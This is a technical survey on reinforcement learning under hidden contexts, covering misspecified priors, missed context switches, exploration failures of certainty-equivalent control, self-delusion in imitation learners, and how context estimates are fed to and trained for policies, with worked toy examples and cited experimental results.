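An agent that updates its belief correctly can still go wrong if it starts from the wrong prior, the probabilities it gives to the contexts before seeing evidence. Suppose the sensor on the invented floor is right 90% of the time, and the agent assumes that half of all floors are wet when 80% are. After a "dry" reading, the agent puts the probability of a wet floor at 10% and walks fast, but the true probability is 31%. The agent averages about 2.4, although it would earn 4 by always walking slowly. The same error can occur when the mix of contexts changes after training.

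Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, put a limit on this loss for Thompson sampling, a method that draws one context at random from the current belief and takes the best action for it. They studied tasks in which the agent chooses among the same options for H rounds and the hidden context sets the average reward of each option. Compared with Thompson sampling that starts from the right prior, the loss over the whole task is at most:

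2 × H² × d × B

Here d is the total-variation distance between the two priors, which is half their L1 distance, and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two options. The square arises because the wrong prior can change the choice in any of the H rounds, and a different choice produces different evidence, which can affect every later round.

With B = 1 and d = 0.01, an agent loses at most 2 points over 10 rounds. Over 50 rounds the limit is 50 points, which is the most any agent could lose. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the H² growth is unavoidable for the worst priors, up to a constant factor, and extended the bound to partially observable decision processes in general.

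In a very long task, evidence will usually correct a wrong belief about the context eventually, as long as the prior gives the true context some probability. A news website can't rely on this, because it may get only a few chances to recommend an article before the visitor leaves. If the prior gives the true context a probability of exactly zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it.

The bound also requires that small changes in the belief cause only small changes in the choice of action. Thompson sampling meets this condition. Simchowitz and colleagues' counterexample is an algorithm that always picks a certain option if the prior gives it any chance of being the best, so even a tiny change in the prior can reverse every choice.

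### When the context switches

If the context can change during an episode, even a perfect estimator is sometimes wrong, because it can detect a change only after seeing its effects. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* contains a theorem on what this delay costs. It compares the best policy that observes the context with the best policy that infers it, and assumes that the second knows exactly how states and contexts evolve. The difference in expected return is at least:

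sum over missed switches of γᵗ × [Q(right action) − Q(action taken)]

Here t is the time of the missed switch, and Q is the value function of the policy that observes the context. Each missed switch therefore reduces the return by at least the loss from one wrong action, even if the agent acts perfectly from then on. This is a lower limit on the loss, whereas the simulation lemma gives an upper limit. The lower limit belongs to the unavoidable part of the loss, and it depends on how many switches the agent misses and how bad the wrong action is each time. If the invented floor's payoffs applied at every step, a robot walking fast from a dry patch onto an unseen wet one would lose 34 at that step, and a robot walking slowly onto a dry patch would lose 6.

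The paper's experiments varied the strength of an agent's motors or steering during an episode. The scores below are averages over three seeds for one training algorithm.

| Task | Context observed | Context inferred | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone take-off | 36.1 | 28.4 | −0.8 |
| Left turn at a junction | 572 | 555 | 500 |

On a third task, swinging up a pole on a cart whose motor sometimes reversed, the agent that inferred the context scored 85.4 and the one that observed it scored 84.5, a difference within the noise. These results probably understate how much switching hurts performance, because the experiments imposed a minimum time between switches, which left fewer to miss. In a version where the motor dropped to half strength, the estimator merged full and half strength into a single context, but the agent still solved the task because the best push was in the same direction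 at both strengths.

### When a wrong estimate changes the evidence

So far we have measured a mistake by the reward it loses. But an agent's actions also determine what it observes next, so a wrong estimate can prevent the observations that would correct it. Suppose the robot in the invented example crosses the floor repeatedly, the floor stays the same, and the reward is the only evidence. A robot that takes a wet floor for dry gets −30 on its first crossing and can then correct the mistake. A robot that takes a dry floor for wet walks slowly and earns 4, as it would on either floor, so it learns nothing and keeps losing 6 points per crossing. After six crossings it has lost 36 points, more than the 34 the first robot lost in one.

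*Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (2021) gives a similar example with two control inputs. If the second input's effect is first estimated as zero, a certainty-equivalent controller never uses that input. The data then contain no evidence about its effect, so the estimate stays at zero however many episodes the agent plays.

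The problem can arise even when the controller uses the best available estimate, the exact average of its belief. In *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed a linear system in which the hidden variable is a constantly changing state. Each sensor reading is proportional to the action multiplied by the hidden state, plus noise, so an action of zero yields only noise. A certainty-equivalent controller's action is proportional to its estimate. When the estimate is close to zero, the action is too, so the next reading is almost uninformative and the estimate tends to stay small.

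They compared the certainty-equivalent controller with an open-loop one, which fixes all its actions in advance. The result depends on a number q, which measures how strongly the information gained from certainty-equivalent actions feeds into the next estimate. When q is very small, no policy can beat the open-loop controller by more than a constant amount, however long the task. When q is large, certainty equivalence beats it by an amount proportional to the length of the task. For a range of values in between, certainty equivalence gains only a constant amount over the open-loop controller. A policy that occasionally takes a larger action to get a clear reading gains an amount proportional to the length of the task, so the loss from never testing the estimate grows without limit. The proofs cover only systems with one state variable and one control.

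This happens because the true-context policy is already given all the information it needs, so it never acts to gather more. A plug-in policy doesn't either. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that if an agent could learn the true state for a small fee, a certainty-equivalent policy would never pay it. Ignoring the value of information can be harmless when readings don't depend on actions. For example, certainty equivalence is optimal in the classical linear-quadratic problem with noisy readings and known dynamics.

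Adding random variation to the actions is a simple remedy. Mania and colleagues studied a certainty-equivalent controller that re-estimates the system as it runs. They showed that if the variance of the added noise at step t shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, total loss over T steps grows only like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average loss per step tends to zero. Random variation is less suitable where a single bad action can break the robot.

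### Treating one's own actions as evidence

An agent can also go wrong by misreading evidence that it produced itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens to a model that learns by predicting what an expert will do. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's behaviour correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize.

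Now the model has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it infers that the prize must be in that box and predicts success with certainty, although the true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The error is a single extra factor in the belief update. Let π(a | c) be the probability that the expert takes action a in context c, and o the observation that follows. The two updates, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, are:

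wrong: new b(c) = b(c) × π(a | c) × P(o | c, a)

right: new b(c) = b(c) × P(o | c, a)

The expert's action is evidence about the context because the expert knew the context when choosing it. The agent chooses its own actions without knowing the context, so Ortega and colleagues treat them as interventions, a term from the theory of causation for setting a variable from outside. The agent then learns about the context only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves.

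Suppose an expert who can see the floor uses the fast gait on 95% of dry floors and 5% of wet ones, and a foot slips on 5% of steps when the floor is dry and 60% when it is wet. An imitator that can't see the floor starts with even odds, takes one fast step and slips. If it correctly updates on the slip alone, it gets an 8% probability that the floor is dry. If it also wrongly counts its own fast step as strong evidence of a dry floor, it gets 61%, and it would count a second fast step as further evidence.

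Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents avoid this mistake if they update their belief using only transition and reward probabilities, as in the earlier Bayes' rule formula. Agents can make it when they use one model both to predict an expert's actions and to choose their own, and the expert had information that the agent lacks. If the observations reveal the context anyway, the agent's own action adds no false evidence, and the two updates give the same belief.

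## Choosing what the policy receives: a best guess, a belief, a set or the raw history

A plug-in policy receives a single best guess of the context, with no measure of its reliability. The policy could instead receive a belief, which assigns probabilities to the possible contexts, a set of contexts that are still plausible, or the raw history, from which it must extract what it needs. An accurate belief keeps all the information in the history that matters for the decision, while a set or a best guess usually loses some of it. A simpler input may still contain enough information and is often easier to learn from, so the choice depends on how much the missing information would improve the policy's decisions.

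### What a probability adds

On the invented floor, walking slowly earns 4 and walking fast earns 10 − 40p on average, where p is the probability that the floor is wet. Suppose the sensor's 80% accuracy is an average over two kinds of reading, half of them 95% accurate and half 65% accurate, and that the sensor reports which kind each reading is.

After a 95% "dry" reading, walking fast earns 10 − 40 × 0.05 = 8 on average. After a 65% "dry" reading, walking fast would earn 10 − 40 × 0.35 = −4, so the robot should walk slowly and earn 4. It should also walk slowly after any "wet" reading. The four kinds of reading are equally common, so a robot that acts on the belief averages (8 + 4 + 4 + 4) ÷ 4 = 5.

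| What the robot acts on | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The reading, treated as the truth | 3 |
| The reading and the sensor's overall accuracy | 4 |
| The reading and its own accuracy | 5 |
| The true floor | 7 |

To earn more than 4, the robot has to know which readings to trust.

This works only if the reported accuracies are right, a property called calibration. If the sensor labels every reading 95% accurate when only 80% are correct, a robot that relies on the label walks fast after every "dry" reading and earns 3 again. If the sensor labels every reading 65%, the robot always walks slowly and earns 4. Overconfidence loses 2 points here and underconfidence loses 1. But calibration alone isn't enough. A sensor that labels every reading 80% is calibrated, but the robot earns only 4 because the label no longer separates good readings from bad ones.

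Training can make up for part of this. A robot that learns by trial and error with the overconfident sensor will find that a fifth of its "95% dry" floors are wet and learn to walk slowly. It then earns 4 instead of 3, but it still can't tell apart the floors that the sensor no longer distinguishes. Calibration matters most when a designer builds the policy separately from the estimator, because the policy then can't learn how reliable the reported numbers are. The same goes for agents with a built-in rule for using uncertainty. In *BECON* (2026), for example, the estimated uncertainty controls how strongly the agent relies on inferred preferences and budgets, so an overconfident estimate would make it rely on them too much.

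### A health app with a noisy stress sensor

*Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (Karine, Klasnja and colleagues, 2023) measures the value of giving a policy probabilities in a simulated phone app that encourages people to walk. At each of up to 50 decision points, the user is either stressed or not, with equal probability. The app can send nothing, a generic message, or a message tailored to one of the two states. The reward is the number of extra steps the user walks, which is up to 50 after a generic message, up to 200 after a correctly tailored one, and zero after a wrongly tailored one.

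Messages also have delayed effects. Each one makes the user more used to messages, which makes the next one less effective. Each wrongly tailored message adds 0.4 to the risk that the user abandons the app, while generic and correctly tailored messages reduce that risk by a tenth. The episode ends if the risk reaches 1, so three wrongly tailored messages in quick succession are enough to end it.

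The app can't observe stress, so the simulation calculates the probability of each state from a noisy sensor reading. Karine and colleagues varied the noise so that the more likely state was wrong between 10% and 41% of the time. They trained some agents on the more likely state alone and others on the probability. They used two learning algorithms: DQN, which learns the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value, and REINFORCE, which directly adjusts the policy towards actions that led to high returns. The table shows how much more reward per episode the agents earned with the probability than with the more likely state alone.

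| Inference error | Gain for DQN | Gain for REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 483 | 282 |
| 17% | 763 | 515 |
| 27% | 518 | 220 |
| 31% | 320 | 99 |
| 41% | 51 (not significant) | −26 (not significant) |

The DQN agent earned about 3,000 per episode when it could observe the true state. When the agents instead received best guesses that were wrong about 40% of the time, both kinds earned roughly half as much as they did with the true state.

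Giving the policy the probability as well as the best guess helps most at moderate error rates. When the sensor is very good, most guesses are right and there are few doubtful cases to identify. At the highest noise level, a typical reading gives the more likely state a probability of only about 0.6, so almost every case is doubtful and the probability adds little to the guess.

At 17% error, the gain comes from how the agents behave when they are uncertain. The REINFORCE agent given probabilities sent fewer tailored messages as its uncertainty rose, and more often sent nothing. The agent given best guesses sent more tailored messages in the same uncertain cases and lost more users.

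All these agents trained on the same kind of noisy input that they faced in testing, so the agents given best guesses could learn how often the guesses were wrong. They did worse because they couldn't tell a confident guess from a doubtful one, like the robot that knows only its sensor's overall accuracy. The experiment didn't include a plug-in policy, which would also face errors that it had never trained on.

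The results come from three random seeds and a favourable setting. The simulation calculates the probabilities from the same noise model that generates the readings, so they are perfectly calibrated, unlike a real stress detector's. The agents could also train for thousands of episodes, far more than one user could provide.

In another test, Karine and colleagues hid from the learning algorithms how bored the user was with messages and how likely the user was to leave. DQN's reward fell to about 1,500 even when it received the true stress state. As the sensor got worse, DQN's reward fell in much the same way whether it received probabilities or guesses. REINFORCE lost much less reward and still did better with probabilities, which suggests that the benefit of a more informative input depends on whether the learning algorithm can use it.

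### Acting to find out

The simulated user's stress is redrawn at random each time, so nothing the app does now can help it to infer stress later. When the context lasts, a belief has a second use, because the agent can plan to improve it. The difference shows in the equations for the value of acting optimally:

with a belief: V(s, b) = maxₐ E[ r + γV(s′, b′) ]

with the true context: V(s, c) = maxₐ E[ r + γV(s′, c) ]

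Here b′ is the belief after the agent sees the result of its action. An action that earns nothing now can still be the best choice if it leads to a more informative b′ and so to better decisions later. A plug-in policy learns from the second equation, where c is the same on both sides, so information has no value.

Suppose the robot in the invented example can first press a foot against the floor. It loses 1 point by doing so, but learns for certain whether the floor is wet.

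| Sensor reading | Act at once | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, 95% accurate | 8 | 8.7 |
| Dry, 65% accurate | 4 | 6.9 |
| Wet, 65% accurate | 4 | 5.1 |
| Wet, 95% accurate | 4 | 3.3 |

The best policy tests after every reading except a confident "wet", and averages about 6.2 instead of 5. It skips the test in that case because the floor is so unlikely to be dry that testing isn't worth losing a point. A plug-in policy never tests, so it still earns 3.

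*VariBAD* was an early demonstration that neural networks can learn such behaviour. Its estimator is a recurrent network, which reads the history one step at a time and keeps a running summary. It outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve for each number in a short code that represents the task. The policy receives these means and spreads along with the state. It trains to maximise the total reward over several episodes of the same task, so it can learn that searching early leads to more reward later.

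One test used a five-by-five grid whose hidden goal stays in the same place across episodes. The best strategy is to search the possible cells without revisiting any, then go straight to the goal in later episodes. Posterior sampling, the extension of Thompson sampling to tasks of this kind, picks one possible goal at random, walks to it by the shortest route, and picks another if the goal isn't there. It revisits cells because it plans each trip as if its guess were right. From the second episode on, the best strategy performed as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. *VariBAD* matched that agent from the third episode, and posterior sampling only by the sixth.

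In simulated running tasks with a hidden target direction or speed, *VariBAD* came close to the performance of a policy given the true context within the first episode, even though it had to use part of that episode to identify the task. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the basic design and also infers a Gaussian belief, but from histories that leave out the agent's actions.

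A policy that receives a belief won't necessarily seek information. It learns to do so only if its actions change the belief during training episodes and the training objective includes the rewards that follow. Another approach is to reward information directly. *C-IDS* (2026) chooses a policy for each episode using an objective that values information about the context. In a simulated task, it achieved near-optimal returns and clearly beat standard POMDP solvers that did not explicitly account for uncertainty in the context.

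### Preparing for a set of contexts

Some contexts can't be inferred before the policy has to act on them. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that has to put a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, and the farther one accepts all sizes. The robot can't learn the peg's size without trying to insert it, but after a few movements it can tell how strongly its arm responds to commands. It should therefore estimate the arm's response and choose a box that accepts every plausible peg size.

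The method gives the policy a set of plausible contexts, described by a centre and a width for each hidden variable. Several neural networks each predict the context from the recent history and the previous set. The average of their predictions becomes the new centre, and the standard deviation the new width. During training, the method draws contexts from the set, estimates how well the policy's action would do in each, and improves the policy on the worst fraction α of them. With α = 1, training optimises the average over the set, and as α approaches 0, it optimises the worst case. On the peg task, α = 0.5 worked best because lower values made the policy too cautious.

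Xie and colleagues tested each policy on 50 contexts drawn from each of 20 new sets and recorded the lowest and the average return. The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with hidden mass, joint friction and joint failures.

| Policy | Peg, lowest | Peg, average | Half-cheetah, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to the whole training range | 43.2 | 75.1 | 2,272 |
| Robust to the initial set, no estimator | 70.6 | 96.9 | 3,806 |
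| Inferred set, trained for average return | 73.7 | 101.3 | 3,774 |
| Inferred set, trained on the worst fraction | 83.4 | 109.5 | 4,146 |
| True context | 78.2 | 122.0 | 4,246 |

In the first two rows, the set of all contexts in the training range is too large, and a policy that prepares for all of them is so cautious that even its average return is poor. The full method did better on these two tasks because it narrowed the set where it could and stayed cautious about the rest. Its lead over the true-context policy in the worst peg cases is within the margin of error, and that policy was trained for average return anyway. On the other two tasks, a small vehicle steering around an obstacle and a four-legged robot, the better methods differed little.

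A set that is too small is dangerous in a different way, because it may leave out the true context. Suppose the robot on the invented floor keeps every floor type with a probability above some cut-off and picks the gait with the best worst case. With a cut-off of 10%, it drops "wet" after a 95% "dry" reading and keeps it after a 65% one, so it earns 5, as much as with the full belief. With a cut-off of 1%, it never rules out a wet floor and earns 4. With a cut-off of 40%, it walks fast after every "dry" reading and earns 3. The right cut-off depends on the rewards, so an estimator without access to them can't choose it. A policy that receives the belief can learn how probable a wet floor must be before it should stop walking fast.

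Calibration is a weak point of this method. Training to minimise squared error pulls each network towards the average of the contexts that fit the history. If the history contains no evidence about a peg's size, the networks could all predict a medium-sized peg, and the set would be too narrow. Their disagreement also partly reflects differences in how they trained rather than ambiguity in the evidence.

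The experiments also don't show whether a policy that receives a set should act to shrink it. Xie and colleagues note that their hidden variables were either impossible to identify or identifiable within a single step, so there was no reason to plan a longer test. A set is a reasonable choice when the designer cares most about bad cases or doesn't trust the estimator's probabilities, but it discards useful information when the probabilities are good and the goal is average return.

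### Leaving it to the history

A designer can avoid choosing a summary by giving the policy the history itself, usually through a recurrent network or a transformer. RL², an early method of this kind, feeds the previous action and reward into a recurrent policy at each step and trains the whole network to maximise reward. In principle, the network can learn to compute a belief internally and to seek information without anyone defining the context.

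A policy that receives the raw history, as in RL², has to learn how to infer the context from rewards, which may be rare or misleading early in training. *VariBAD* without its explicit belief and the extra training that teaches its estimator to predict states and rewards reduces to RL². In the running tasks, only these two of the tested methods adapted within one episode. RL² did worse than *VariBAD* on the task with a hidden running direction, and its training was slower and less stable. This suggests that the explicit belief and the extra training help, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

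### How the context enters the network

The most common way to give the policy network the estimate, whatever its form, is concatenation, which appends it to the state as extra inputs. Beukman and colleagues argue that this ignores the different roles of state and context, because the state describes the situation while the context determines how the agent should respond to it.

They use an adapter instead, a small network inserted between two layers of the policy. A second network, called a hypernetwork, reads the context and outputs the adapter's weights. If x is the signal between the two layers, A the adapter and H the hypernetwork, the next layer receives:

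x + A(x; H(c))

The context thus changes the calculation the network performs on the state. An earlier design, cGate, also lets the context modify the state's features, but only by multiplying each feature by a number. The adapter can learn this operation and others.

The adapter had its clearest advantage when some context inputs were irrelevant. Beukman and colleagues trained agents to balance poles of different lengths and added 0, 1, 20 or 100 inputs that had no effect on the task. They set these inputs to 1 in training and 0 in testing. With no irrelevant inputs, all three designs came close to the maximum score. With 20, concatenation and cGate did much worse, while the adapter did better with 100 irrelevant inputs than concatenation did with 20. The pattern was similar when the irrelevant inputs varied randomly, and on a simulated four-legged robot. The test is demanding because a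 network can't learn that an input is irrelevant if it never varies in training, but it is realistic for designers who aren't sure which variables matter.

These agents received the true context. When Beukman and colleagues made the context noisy or wrong, the adapter did only about as well as concatenation, and it generally got worse as the noise increased. An adapter therefore doesn't protect a policy against a bad estimate. The adapter they tested also took longer to train.

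### When contexts demand opposite actions

How the context enters the network matters more if a hidden variable can reverse the agent's controls. Let c be 1 for normal controls and −1 for reversed ones. If the right command under normal controls is u, the right command in general is c × u. Benad and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with concatenated inputs can't represent such a product exactly over a continuous range of inputs. Each ReLU unit outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network can only compute functions made of flat pieces, and the product is curved. A hypernetwork can represent the product exactly, because the weights it outputs multiply the state's features.

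The theorem is less damaging to concatenation than it may appear. If c is exactly 1 or −1 and u lies between −1 and 1, two ReLU units are enough:

c × u = max(u + c, 0) + max(−u − c, 0) − 1

The formula goes wrong when c is an uncertain estimate in between. If c = 0 and u = 0, it gives −1, a full-strength command in one direction, while the product gives 0. A larger network can approximate the product arbitrarily closely, so the issue is how easily a network learns it and how it behaves on imprecise estimates. The theorem also doesn't apply to transformers, which can multiply their inputs.

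Benad and colleagues built an agent, DMA\*-SH, that infers an eight-number code from recent transitions. A single hypernetwork turns the code into adapter weights, which the policy, the value function and a model of the dynamics share. They compared it with other designs on the same control tasks and scale as before.

| What the policy receives | One policy can serve every context | Mostly reversed or swapped controls |
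|---|---|---|
| True context, concatenated | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| True context, through an adapter | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Raw history | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Inferred code, basic estimator, concatenated | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Inferred bell-curve code, concatenated | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Inferred code, improved estimator, concatenated | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Inferred code, improved estimator, shared hypernetwork | 0.76 | 0.80 |

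The last two rows use the same improved estimator, so the rise from 0.75 to 0.80 comes from how the code enters the networks. Sharing the hypernetwork also seems to help, because a version with a separate one for each network learned more slowly and earned less reward on the four tasks used for that comparison. Training with the improved estimator and shared hypernetwork took 79% longer than with the basic estimator and concatenation. The raw-history agent isn't directly comparable because it used a different learning algorithm and many more parameters.

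The best agent's code carried less information about the context than the codes of the two simpler versions. In one task, the hidden variables were an object's mass and whether the controls were reversed. The best agent's code separated the two control directions but distinguished less between masses, which barely affected the right action. A policy needs the parts of the context that change its decisions, and extra detail can make learning noisier.

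Bell-curve codes, like those in *VariBAD*, may suit reversed controls poorly. Training penalises the estimator for codes far from a single bell curve, usually centred on zero. This works well for friction or mass, where nearby values need similar actions. Normal and reversed controls need two well-separated codes, but the penalty pulls both towards the middle, where a code corresponds to neither. A policy that blends its responses there will average "push left" and "push right" and barely push, and a small error in the code can reverse its action.

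Benad and colleagues offer this as the reason *VariBAD* failed on two of their tasks, but their table only weakly supports it. On the tasks with reversed or swapped controls, the bell-curve code scored 0.73, against 0.72 for the basic estimator without the penalty. The problem also lies in the code and the training, not in the idea of a belief. With two possible contexts, a belief is a single probability, and a value of one half means the agent doesn't know which way its controls work, which it could find out with a small test push.

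## Training the estimator: what it should predict and from whose experience

In Benad and colleagues' tests, the best code carried less information about the context than simpler agents' codes. A designer can choose what an estimator learns to predict and whose experience it learns from, though they can't list in advance which details it should keep.

### Four targets

Let h be the recent history of states and actions, and let φ(h) be the estimator's output. Each of the four common training targets has its own loss, averaged over many histories. The double bars stand for the size of a difference, so the first three losses are squared errors.

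| Target | Loss |
|---|---|
| The true parameters, c | ‖φ(h) − c‖² |
| A learned encoding of the parameters, μ(c) | ‖φ(h) − μ(c)‖² |
| The next state, s′ | ‖f(s, a, φ(h)) − s′‖² |
| The policy's own loss | the policy's loss when it acts on s and φ(h) |

Yu and colleagues trained their estimator to predict the true parameters. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) calls this explicit online system identification, and calls methods that infer a learned code implicit. Predicting the parameters is ordinary supervised learning because the simulator provides the true values, and an engineer can check an estimated mass with a scale.

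But the history may not determine the parameters. When a motor drives a pendulum at its pivot, the motion depends on gravity g, length l and mass m only through g/l and m × l². A pendulum with half the normal length, half the normal gravity and the normal mass moves exactly like one with normal length, normal gravity and a quarter of the mass. If the two are equally likely, an estimator minimises its squared error by predicting the average of their parameters, which is 0.75 times the normal length and gravity and 0.625 times the normal mass. These averages make m × l² about 0.35 times its normal value instead of 0.25, so a policy that acts on the estimate will apply about 40% too much torque.

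A learned encoding can avoid this. In RMA, a network μ compresses the parameters into a short code. Because μ is trained together with the policy, it can give the same code to parameters that call for the same actions. The estimator then predicts the code. Squared error is still a crude measure because it treats all errors of the same size alike, whereas on the invented floor, mistaking wet for dry lost 34 and mistaking dry for wet lost 6.

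The next-state target requires transitions known to share a context, but not the parameters themselves. A second network, f, predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the estimator's output, and both networks learn from the prediction error. If the loss is the negative log-probability f gives to the real next state, even a perfect estimate can lower it by no more than the predictive headroom. A hidden variable that barely changes the next state therefore has little influence on training, even if it changes the best action, and a variable that changes only the rewards has no influence. *MAVEN* (2026), a method for flying agile quadrotor drones, covers that last case by training its estimator to predict the immediate reward as well as the next step of the motion.

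Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained the estimator with the policy's own loss. The estimator outputs a code, the policy picks an action given that code, and the value function scores the action. Backpropagation computes how a small change in the code would change the score, and training adjusts the estimator to raise the score. They argue that a policy that can't learn any more after deployment needs only the information relevant to its own behaviour, not a full account of the dynamics.

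The estimator learns from a policy and a value function that are still being trained. If the policy ignores the code, the estimator has nothing to learn from, so the code remains uninformative and the policy gains nothing by using it. Ndir and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and address it by training the policy and the estimator together from the start.

### Identifying the context and acting well

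Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, give precise definitions of what a code z can preserve from a history h:

- The code is observation sufficient if it keeps all the information about the context that the history contains: I(c; z) = I(c; h).
- It is weakly control sufficient if some policy that sees only the state and the code earns as much as the best true-context policy.
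- It is strongly control sufficient if the optimal value of every action given the code equals its optimal value given the true context: Q\*(s, a, z) = Q\*(s, a, c) for every context that can produce z.

In the Resistance grid world, the failure rate changes the actions' values but not the best route. A code that never changes is therefore weakly control sufficient there, but it is neither observation sufficient nor strongly control sufficient.

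Keeping all the evidence doesn't guarantee good actions, as Gu and colleagues show with a single decision between two actions. Two contexts are equally likely, and the reward is 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one. If a signal identifies the context correctly 80% of the time, a code that preserves the signal is observation sufficient, but the best policy using it averages only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 1 for the true-context policy. A better estimator wouldn't close this gap of 0.4, because it comes from unavoidable ambiguity.

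Gu and colleagues also state that a strongly control sufficient code is always observation sufficient. Their proof assumes that contexts with different transitions have different action values. This assumption fails if the transitions lead to different states of equal value, because a code could merge the two contexts without changing any action value. It is therefore safer to treat the claim as a description of typical tasks than as a theorem.

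Training the estimator to predict the true parameters is meant to achieve observation sufficiency, while training it on the policy's loss is meant to achieve weak control sufficiency. Squared error doesn't quite achieve the first, because it trains the estimator to output an average, which doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The exception is a context with two values, such as 0 for a dry floor and 1 for a wet one, where the average is the probability that the floor is wet and therefore gives the whole belief. Even then, a plug-in policy trained only on 0 and 1 may respond badly to an estimate of 0.35.

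### The two phases of RMA

Kumar and colleagues trained their controller in two phases. In the first, the simulator sets 17 numbers: the mass and position of the load (three numbers), the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the ground. The network μ compresses them into eight. The policy receives these eight numbers along with the robot's state and previous action. Reinforcement learning adjusts both μ and the policy to increase the return. This phase took 1.2 billion simulated steps and about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

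In the second phase, the policy and μ stay fixed while the estimator learns. It starts with random weights and repeats three steps:

1. The robot walks in simulation, with the policy acting on the estimator's current output.
2. The simulator stores each stretch of 50 states and actions together with the correct code, μ(c).
3. Supervised learning moves the estimator's outputs towards the correct codes.

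Training the estimator took 80 million steps and three hours. The robot acts on the wrong code much of the time, especially early on, but the training label is always the correct code. The estimator therefore learns to recover the correct code from the kind of motion its own mistakes produce.

Yu and colleagues first tried a simpler method, training the estimator only on recordings of the policy acting on the true parameters. The combined system did much worse than the policy with true parameters, because the recordings contained none of the awkward motion that follows a wrong estimate. They then collected more data with the policy acting on the estimates, added it to the old data, and trained the estimator again. After three to five rounds of this, performance was close to that of the policy with true parameters.

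Recordings of a policy that knows the true context can also mislead the estimator, because the policy's actions reveal the context. The estimator may then take the robot's own fast step as evidence of a dry floor, when only a step by an expert who knows the floor's condition would be. Ortega and colleagues described this error as self-delusion. Collecting data while the robot acts on the estimator's outputs removes the false clue, because the robot's actions then depend on what it has observed and not on the hidden truth.

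An estimator that learns from a fixed dataset can't collect such data. The method also doesn't change the policy after the first phase, so the policy gets no training with wrong codes unless the designer retrains it.

In Kumar and colleagues' simulation tests, a version that estimated the 17 raw parameters succeeded in 56.5% of episodes. The policy without context succeeded in 62.4%, the version using the inferred code in 73.5%, and the version given the true code in 76.2%. The version that estimated raw parameters walked slightly farther than the policy without context (1.17 metres against 1.13) but fell sooner. Kumar and colleagues concluded that estimating the parameters explicitly is difficult and unnecessary. Their test made it especially difficult, because the estimator had to infer the strength of 12 separate motors from half a second of walking. Comparisons published since these 2021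 results are less one-sided.

### Comparing the targets

In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared all of the four targets except the learned encoding. They used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm throughout and trained each estimator together with its policy, so the policies learned from estimates, unlike a plug-in policy.

The first task was to swing up a pendulum whose gravity, length and mass each varied from 0.1 to 2 times the normal value. The policy with the true context had an average return of −384, and the policy without context had −575. The table shows the returns with estimators, averaged over ten training runs. To combine transitions, one network averages them, another processes them in order (an LSTM, a type of recurrent network), and a transformer learns which ones to give most weight.

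| Target | Averaging | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters | −522 | −448 | −420 |
| Next state | −596 | −465 | −415 |
| Policy's own loss | −511 | −441 | −382 |

With a transformer, all three targets closed most of the gap, and the policy's own loss closed all of it. The network mattered more than the target. Replacing averaging with a transformer raised the return by 102 to 181 points, while changing the transformer's target changed the return by at most 38. Averaging gives every transition equal weight, including those that reveal little about the context.

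The pendulum's motion isn't enough to determine all three parameters, which may have put the true-parameter target at a disadvantage. But training on the policy's own loss also beat that target when only length and mass varied, both of which can be determined from the motion (−258 against −283 with transformers). The size of the code mattered too. Transformers trained to predict the next state scored −482 with a two-number code and −415 with four, although two numbers are enough in principle to describe the motion.

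The second task used a real robot arm, which had to push a box to within 3 centimetres of a target. The policies trained in simulation, where the box's mass and two friction coefficients varied. In a harder version, the box's centre of mass also varied. Each policy then made five attempts on the real robot with each of 12 combinations of box and table surface. The results in the table are averages over three training runs.

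| Target | Return, centred weight | Success | Return, off-centre weight | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | −359 | 69% | −541 | 32% |
| True parameters | −340 | 71% | −570 | 33% |
| Next state | −315 | 78% | −496 | 48% |
| Policy's own loss | −322 | 78% | −592 | 31% |

With the off-centre weight, the estimator trained on true parameters gave a return 29 points lower than using no context. That difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, and the success rates are almost equal, so the safest reading is that this estimator didn't help. Training on the next-state target gave the best average return in both versions. Training on the policy's own loss gave a low average return, largely because one of its three runs failed even in simulation. Its best run succeeded in 63% of attempts, more than any other policy in the harder version.

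Simulation was a poor guide to how useful an estimator would be on the real robot. With centred weight, the simulated returns were −286 with the true context and −287 without it, so the listed parameters seemed to matter little. Yet every estimator helped on the real robot, possibly because the estimators also picked up differences between simulation and reality that weren't among the listed parameters. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

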